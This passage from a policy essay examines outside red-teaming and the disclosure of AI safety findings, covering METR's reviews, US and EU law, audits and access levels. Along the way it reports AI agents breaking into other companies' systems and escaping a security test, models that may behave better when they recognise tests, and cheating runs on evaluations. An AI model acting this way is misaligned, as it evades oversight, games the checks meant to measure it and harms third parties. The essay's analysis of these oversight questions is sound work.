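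A stock market listing might also give some outsiders a reason to look for flaws. Traders can bet that a company's share price will fall, then publish damaging information about it. Nobody seems to have done this with a red-team finding yet, but a trader who found a serious jailbreak could profit from announcing it before the company had time to fix it.

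## Does public disclosure change what companies do?

Companies often change something after outsiders find a flaw, but a change that follows publication doesn't prove that publication caused it. The company might have made the same change if the tester had reported the flaw privately. To judge the cause, it helps to know what the company had already decided, who was putting pressure on it and when.

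### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens set out this test while asking how to tell whether the European Union lacks accountability.

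For a red-team finding, accountability means that the public gets the information, someone can question the company about it, and consequences can follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that these consequences can be positive as well as negative, so a company that handles a bad finding well might gain customers. Just knowing that consequences are possible may lead a company to behave better, even if they don't follow every time.

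Bovens doubted that reporting to the general public amounts to full accountability, because the public often cannot pass formal judgment or impose a sanction. Many AI findings reach only that audience. If a reader finds a gap in a system card, usually nobody is required to answer their questions.

### OpenAI's response to METR's advice on gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 offers an unusually clear record of advice a company received and followed. OpenAI explained in the model card that once such a model is released, attackers can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the company can't add safeguards or revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried retraining the model for harm to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations.

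| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations, partly addressed one, and didn't adopt the other eight. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine, perhaps because it included the partial one. It implemented five of the six that METR considered urgent and partly addressed the sixth, but implemented only three of the other 11.

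Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as highly dangerous. After METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI fixed problems that had made models look better than they were and retested all the models.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for that classification. It replied that it makes a "holistic" judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance. It didn't share those thresholds or explain the reasoning behind them, and METR couldn't make it do so.

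OpenAI made these changes before releasing the model, and METR didn't publish its review until October, so the publication can't have caused them. OpenAI may have been more careful because it expected outsiders to write about its response, and it reported its own count in the model card. But the simplest explanation is that it had asked for technical advice and found much of it useful. OpenAI had also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

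OpenAI asked METR to remove one thing from the review, a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR had used it to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, which is normal for a company, but the removal left readers without some of the best evidence of what the advice had changed.

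### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed every time that the risk was low or very low, but it often disagreed with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

The first review covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions by the models that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR thought Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. Anthropic revised its report several times during the review. In its reply, it largely agreed with METR and with a separate review by its own staff, and it listed possible improvements in an appendix. It published before settling the remaining disagreements.

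The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), describes the process in more detail. METR reports that it asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points about Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Anthropic a draft of its criticism on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections it dropped was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, although a model could also pick up bad goals at other stages.

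Most of the objections METR dropped concerned how Anthropic explained or supported its claims, not how it protected the model. Anthropic had improved its argument, which is useful but doesn't by itself make a model safer. METR also softened or withdrew some criticisms because Anthropic gave it private information that never appeared in the report. That information may have justified the changes, but the public couldn't see it. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and recommended the earlier one, so readers could at least see its original objections.

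METR's main disagreement remained. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognize Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better in them, and it wanted Anthropic to study how much this affected the results. It also wanted the company to monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, up from 10%.

#### The survey of 16 employees

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

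Five respondents had at first given a different answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

The survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance," so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also objected that the survey's title and introduction presented it as a test for ruling a danger level in or out, which might have nudged staff toward reassuring answers.

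METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. Those corrections are worthwhile but minor compared with the objection that the survey couldn't support the conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because other evidence was reassuring, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research after months of public use.

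A model's public use is a strange basis for a safety review, because it can reassure people only after the company has taken the risk of releasing the model. The March review, done when Opus 4.6 had been out for weeks, also relied partly on this reasoning. Neither review could have affected the decision to release it.

#### What Anthropic changed later

It is harder to tell whether these criticisms influenced Anthropic's later work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also has an updated threshold for automated AI research, based on the pace of progress. METR had objected in May that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. The updated threshold fits METR's advice well, but Anthropic was already watching for signs of acceleration when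 METR reviewed the February report.

The timing of announcements can mislead readers about whether disclosure prompted a change. In its March 12 review, METR recommended red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents, and on March 26 METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks doing so. That work must have started before METR published its recommendation, so the publication did not prompt it.

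Jurkovic and colleagues based their lightweight October review only on Anthropic's internal report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that they questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low. METR was more critical in its November review but still agreed that the risk had been low, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous.

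METR did get one thing it had publicly asked for. In both its March and May reviews, it said it wanted Anthropic to lose the power to veto publication and keep only the power to redact. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. In a Japanese news story, Akinai (2026) reported that Anthropic had no veto over the resulting risk analysis. METR's requests may have helped, but the announcement also followed a summer of embarrassing break-ins, which had given Anthropic a stronger reason to bring in outsiders.

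### How one disclosure led to others

The break-ins provide the best evidence that public disclosure can change a company's behavior. OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search for its own cases and showed it what to look for. OpenAI had no power over Anthropic, and the notice wasn't about Anthropic's models.

Anthropic then found another case because it was gathering transcripts for an outside group, METR, to look at. While doing this in August, it discovered a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that these contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases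 of similar or worse severity.

The fourth case also affects how we should read METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6. When METR took comfort from the lack of major incidents since the model's release, an early version had already broken into a real company's systems during a test. METR was referring to public use, so the break-in doesn't contradict its statement, but it does show that a lack of reported incidents proves little when nobody has searched properly.

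Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals." The company later backed away from this claim, and Dario Amodei accepted that it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security but also to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also announced changes to the company's practices.

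### What followed the Hugging Face reports

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on August 18, eight days before the two long reports on the Hugging Face attack came out, so the reports can't have caused that decision. Axios also reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so the reports may not have caused the new rules either.

In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, so this pause also had a separate cause.

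In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the rules it now follows. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. The reports may have influenced these rules, but so may the attack itself and the September incident.

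OpenAI's earlier behavior suggests that publicity mattered somewhat. In early July, when the public knew nothing, the company resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. After Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. But by then its models had also harmed another company, which would have been a good reason to stop even without publicity. We can't separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the harm.

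On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the attack, patterns across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents. OpenAI's agreement with METR had kept the investigators from asking whether the agents' behavior was part of a broader pattern, so the hearing gave METR a chance to discuss a closely related subject. It also involved the Senate, which, unlike METR, can demand answers and eventually pass laws. But the hearing couldn't have caused OpenAI's September pause, which was almost over by then.

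### What followed the GAO report

After GAO got four chatbots to produce terrorist attack plans, Senator Hassan announced that she was preparing hearings. Mascaro reported that Hassan takes over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new year. GAO's report clearly gave the hearings their subject, but it was only one of their causes. Hassan had requested the audit herself, and without her new position she would have had much less power to arrange hearings.

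The hearings are still only planned. If she calls the companies' executives, they will have to explain why their safeguards failed, which none of them has yet done publicly in any detail. A CBS News headline quoted her as saying "We need to act now," but a hearing by itself doesn't fix a safeguard or impose a penalty.

The safeguard improvements the companies reported came before GAO published its report, and at least some may have been part of ordinary new releases. GAO had also shared its findings privately, which could have contributed. The public report put little pressure on any single company, because customers who wanted to switch to a safer chatbot couldn't tell from it which one to choose.

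### What happened when researchers named companies

Older research from a related field suggests that naming companies can change what they do. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named three companies and showed that each company's software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament, added two companies, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

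| Company | Named in the first test? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had error rates close to those the named companies had started with, which makes it less likely that the whole industry had improved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there were only five companies, the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name, and they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. The named companies could also have improved more on this particular kind of photograph than on others.

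This applies only partly to AI red teaming. The facial-analysis test gave each company a single number that anyone could understand, and researchers could repeat the test on the same photographs. Improving accuracy also made the software a better product. A chatbot that refuses more requests may be safer but more annoying to use, so the company has less to gain from fixing the problems red teamers find. Gray Swan's tracker is probably the closest equivalent, because it names models and includes repeated tests. GAO's results don't name the models, so they could hardly have the same effect.

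### What happened when researchers published software flaws

Disclosure also seems to speed up repairs to ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies released fixes before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a company that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public.

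Suppose a company has a 1% chance each day of fixing an undisclosed flaw. It would fix half of such flaws within about 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would fix half within about 27 days. These daily chances are invented, but an effect of this size would matter to users.

The study also found that companies responded more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw. Perhaps companies took an established center more seriously, which would support the case for a similar body for AI. But the study was observational, and people don't publish flaws at random. A researcher might be more likely to publish one when a fix is nearly ready, for example. Arora and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how serious the flaws were, and found consistent results in a second dataset.

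Public disclosure may well speed up fixes for language models too, but these fixes are often only partial, so faster updates could still leave users exposed.

### Is red teaming a show of safety?

Some critics think red teaming reassures the public more than it protects it. Feffer and colleagues made this case in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), after comparing real exercises and the research literature. They found that exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They saw value in red teaming but warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater."

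The main problem with the best recent work is that it leaves out some of the most important questions. METR stated exactly what it covered in its review of gpt-oss and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't cover questions such as whether OpenAI should release the model or whether its safeguards had been adequate. Excluding such questions can protect a company from an awkward conclusion, even when the scope is clearly stated.

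The critics have a stronger case when they complain that there is no pass mark. OpenAI wouldn't show METR the thresholds it used for gpt-oss. Anthropic's survey could have produced the same result whether its staff thought the danger was remote or almost as likely as not. METR also complained that Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave for its behavior to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without a pass mark, a company can decide that almost any result is acceptable.

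Comparisons are often weak too. METR found 5 cheating runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 by Opus 4.6, but it used different software and detection methods for each model, so it warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous. eWeek (2026) highlighted METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

Defenders can reply that a test designed for easy comparison may miss the worst behavior. OpenAI argues that a standard set of tools can be right for comparing models, but can make a model look weaker than it is if the tools lack features the model needs. It wants evaluators to describe the behavior and safeguards they tested, the tools they used, how they tried to draw out the behavior and how much effort they allowed. That would help readers understand a result even when they couldn't compare it with another. The METR result that eWeek reported supports this view,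 since readers learned how much the scoring mattered only because METR published the alternatives.

Defenders can also point to real changes. OpenAI fixed a faulty biology test before releasing gpt-oss, and Anthropic found a break-in because it was preparing records for METR. A mere show of safety wouldn't have produced either result. But in both cases the company had invited the outsiders it worked with, and it could act on what it learned without giving up a product.

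METR has something like a pass mark of its own. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserves "critical" for problems that would probably change a report's main conclusion. It didn't use that grade in either of its 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, though it said in May that it might have done so without reassuring evidence from elsewhere. In its account of the process, METR doesn't mention any duty for Anthropic to delay or withdraw a model if METR raises a critical objection.

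## What does the law require, and what would stronger rules add?

No US law in force obliges Anthropic to hold back a model because METR objects to it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only state law in force on the safety of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has gone further, at least on paper. The safety duties in its AI Act have applied to the makers of such models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

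| Rule | Must outsiders test the model? | Must findings be written down? | Who sees them? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, internal tests are enough | Yes | Regulators, on request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, in a report to the regulator | The regulator, and sometimes the public in summary | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
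| California SB 53 | No | Only in summary | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Only in summary | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No, but outsiders must audit the company from 2028 | Yes, in reports on new models | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No, access is voluntary | Yes, in classified assessments of hacking ability | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | None |

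No regulator seems to have announced a fine under any of these rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety policy called for. OpenAI denied this, and California doesn't seem to have taken a public position.

### Europe's law and its Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test it adversarially and document the tests. But the Act accepts internal testing, so a developer can comply without giving outsiders access to the model.

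The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company must have both its own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

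The exception for similar models probably matters more, because companies often release several related models in a row and make their own case that each new one is no riskier.

The Code also requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code never specifies what this means in practice. Current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative can all count as appropriate. A company could therefore defend quite limited access as normal for the industry.

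The Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through an API or even to source code. This stronger power has attracted less attention, though no other rule in the table lets outsiders test a model against the company's wishes. The Office doesn't appear to have used it yet, or at least hasn't said so.

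### What regulators learn and the public doesn't

A company that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of launch. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain which exception applied. The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The public summary might therefore not mention an outside evaluation that the AI Office has read in full.

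California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The report must also cover "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," which a company could do by writing that METR tested the model for 10 business days. The company decides how much of the outside evaluators' work to include in its summary of results. Anthropic's single sentence about outside testing of Opus 5.5 mentioned a result, so it may have gone beyond what the law required.

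SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. In principle, this covers a summary that misrepresents a tester's findings, but anyone trying to prove the misrepresentation would need the full findings, which the tester may have promised to keep confidential.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary that does not identify the companies, so a reader might learn that four incidents occurred but not that three came from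 the same company.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack to California. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *The Guardian* that they had long worried about weak reporting requirements.

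### Illinois adds an audit

New York first passed a rather different law, then amended it to follow California's. New York's law will give companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois joined them in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states use the same core template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework." That will be a fair description in a year or two, but as of early December 2026, companies have to obey only California's law.

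Illinois is the only one of the three to require an audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls these "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models," but they may turn out to be less like red teaming than that phrase suggests. An auditor can check that a company followed its written procedures without trying to break a safeguard, and a company that promised very little in its framework might pass easily.

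The audits also don't start until January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Many of its other substantive duties also begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### Voluntary access in Washington

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

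Ropes & Gray (2026) call this the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI, which seems to overlook the tests CAISI was already doing. The order could still improve access, since 30 days is about twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5. But it covers only hacking and provides for nondisclosure requirements. Under its terms, this part also cannot be read as authority for a mandatory license. Nobody has to announce whether a company took part, so the public may not know that a test happened.

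The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

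None of these is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force, but they may still have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which deals with other uses of AI, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

Congress could override the state laws much more securely. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In November, Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, proposed letting states keep any rule that protects people more than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide which rules qualify, which could be hard if a state rule required companies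 to publish more findings but undergo less frequent audits.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws.

### Whistleblowers and contracted testers

If a company keeps a finding secret, someone who knows about it can still report it, but their protection depends heavily on who employs them. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois will likewise require confidential channels and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

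The California protection doesn't cover testers who work for METR or Apollo, because they aren't employees of the developer. It also wouldn't have covered Nathan Labenz, who lost his place on OpenAI's GPT-4 red team. California's legislature tried to cover contractors and unpaid advisers in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 protects employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists. Tomek Korbak might therefore get little help from this law even if OpenAI did dismiss him over his contact with METR.

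New York's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect, because it covers individuals who work as independent contractors. That could help a freelance red-teamer, but probably not someone on the staff of a testing organization. The EU's whistleblower directive is the broadest. It covers the self-employed, contractors and people who work for contractors, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act violations. But to get full protection, a tester usually has to report to the company or an authority before going to the press.

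### What a stock-market listing adds

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it took on duties to investors that none of the AI laws impose. A listed company has to report to them regularly, and it can't mislead them about anything a reasonable investor would consider important.

This duty is weaker than it sounds. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main antifraud rule, though they can sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading. A company that never mentions an outside test is therefore fairly safe under that rule. But if it writes that outside testing supported its conclusions while knowing that the tester had serious doubts, it may have told investors a half-truth. That risk gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the statement about testing.

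The rules for a prospectus are stricter, since a company can be liable for leaving out a required fact even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. Courts have also let investors sue companies that described a risk as possible when it had already happened. Anthropic therefore had a good legal reason to include actual break-ins by four of its models among the warnings in its 2026 prospectus. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven research. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required the company to disclose either publicly at that time.

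Listed companies must also disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data, so it would probably not apply if the company's model broke into someone else's.

Securities law protects some testers whom the AI laws don't cover. It bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court also extended protection from retaliation to employees of a listed company's private contractors. An employee of a testing firm hired by Anthropic might therefore be protected for reporting that Anthropic had misled shareholders about the firm's findings. Securities law would not protect that employee for reporting only that the model was dangerous.

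### Audits, and how much to take on trust

Most outside tests in 2026 happened because a company agreed to them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that other industries don't work this way. Boeing alone wouldn't decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and drug companies don't make the final judgment on their own trials. The argument is good, but Boeing is an awkward example because US regulators had let the company's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

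Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole companies instead of tests of single models. Auditors would examine the company's models, internal use of AI, information security and how it makes safety decisions. Testers with only API access, as METR had for Opus 5.5, can't see most of this.

The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, which it recommends as the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information, examine the company more broadly and rely less on what it tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at levels 3 and 4, so a law requiring them today would be impossible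 to comply with.

The labels would be useful even without a law. A system card can call both METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 and its much deeper later work at Anthropic "external testing", but a stated level would let readers tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. That would help with cases like Mythos 5.2, where METR's observations were of an early snapshot.

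The main worry about audits is that they will become a routine checklist after a few years. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the board the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The proposal is reasonable, but it needs legislation and doesn't solve the shortage of people who can do the audits.

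The FRONTIER Act would write part of this into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026), days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a security test (Reuters, 2026). Also on July 23, other lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act," which would let federal authorities halt models.

Under the FRONTIER bill as introduced, large developers would have to undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish the report with redactions. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier, who would assess them continuously and have access to unredacted records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.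 The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a final one.

This would give an outsider's worst finding a definite consequence, which METR's "critical" grade doesn't have. It would also create a pass mark of sorts, because the verifier would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That mark is very vague, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a lot of risk.

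Developers would still hire their own verifiers. The bill addresses this conflict of interest through licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports and a yearly GAO report on how independent verifiers are. Nat Purser, policy director at the auditing group AVERI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement on Capitol Releases, though she still wanted improvements. AVERI, where Brundage also works, would benefit from such a law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

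### What counts as enough access?

Auditors and regulators also need a shared way to describe access. Charnock and colleagues separate three things that companies tend to lump together, which are what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels:

| Level | What testers can do | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
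|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers ("black box") | Very little | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | See some of the model's internal workings | A substantial amount | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | See everything and retrain the model | Comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or when the release depends on the result |

By this scheme, even some of the best-known tests of 2026 had only black-box access to the model. Access still counts as black-box when testers can read a model's written reasoning and switch off its filters, as the UK AI Security Institute could with GPT-6 Astra. Examining the model's internal activity might have helped the institute work out how far the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected the results.

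The time testers get varies just as much. Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 business days. With more time, testers can fix a faulty test and run it again, which reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. Companies therefore stand to gain too.

Companies object mainly on security grounds. Even partial access to a model's internal numbers can let an expert work out details of its design, and someone who tests for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. A tester could also misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks, drug companies and others already handle such risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and secure reading rooms. Testers can also analyze a model through a controlled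 interface without holding a copy of it.

Companies also complain that supervising outsiders takes staff time. In response, the paper suggests standard terms and a single contact person. At OpenAI, the contact role may be hard to fill after Korbak's dismissal.

The levels only describe access, so a company can still choose the lowest. They would have more effect if the AI Office used them to define "appropriate" access under the Code. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels already match the Code's three standards, but the AI Office would have to agree.

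### Who should pay the testers?

A tester with excellent access may still go easy on a client it wants to keep. In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, so contributions would grow with the industry. For companies investing $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million each, close to what large US companies pay their financial auditors.

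Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too attached to one company. But each new assessor would have to learn how the company works, and for some risks there may be only a handful of qualified groups to rotate between.

Competitors who pool money and jointly decide who inspects them could face antitrust problems. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the Meridian Institute initially ran it on the companies' behalf.

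A bigger gap in the plan is that a company that dislikes the fund's choice of assessor can refuse to give the assessor access. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund has few ways to impose sanctions.

### Investigating after something goes wrong

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that companies would log every case in which an agent seriously violated its users' intentions, and that independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already counted 44 incidents in its work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

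The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also run automated searches of the training data to see how often a model had behaved similarly during training, and whether it had been rewarded for it. In the most thorough investigations, the company would retrain a model without part of that data and check whether the behavior disappeared.

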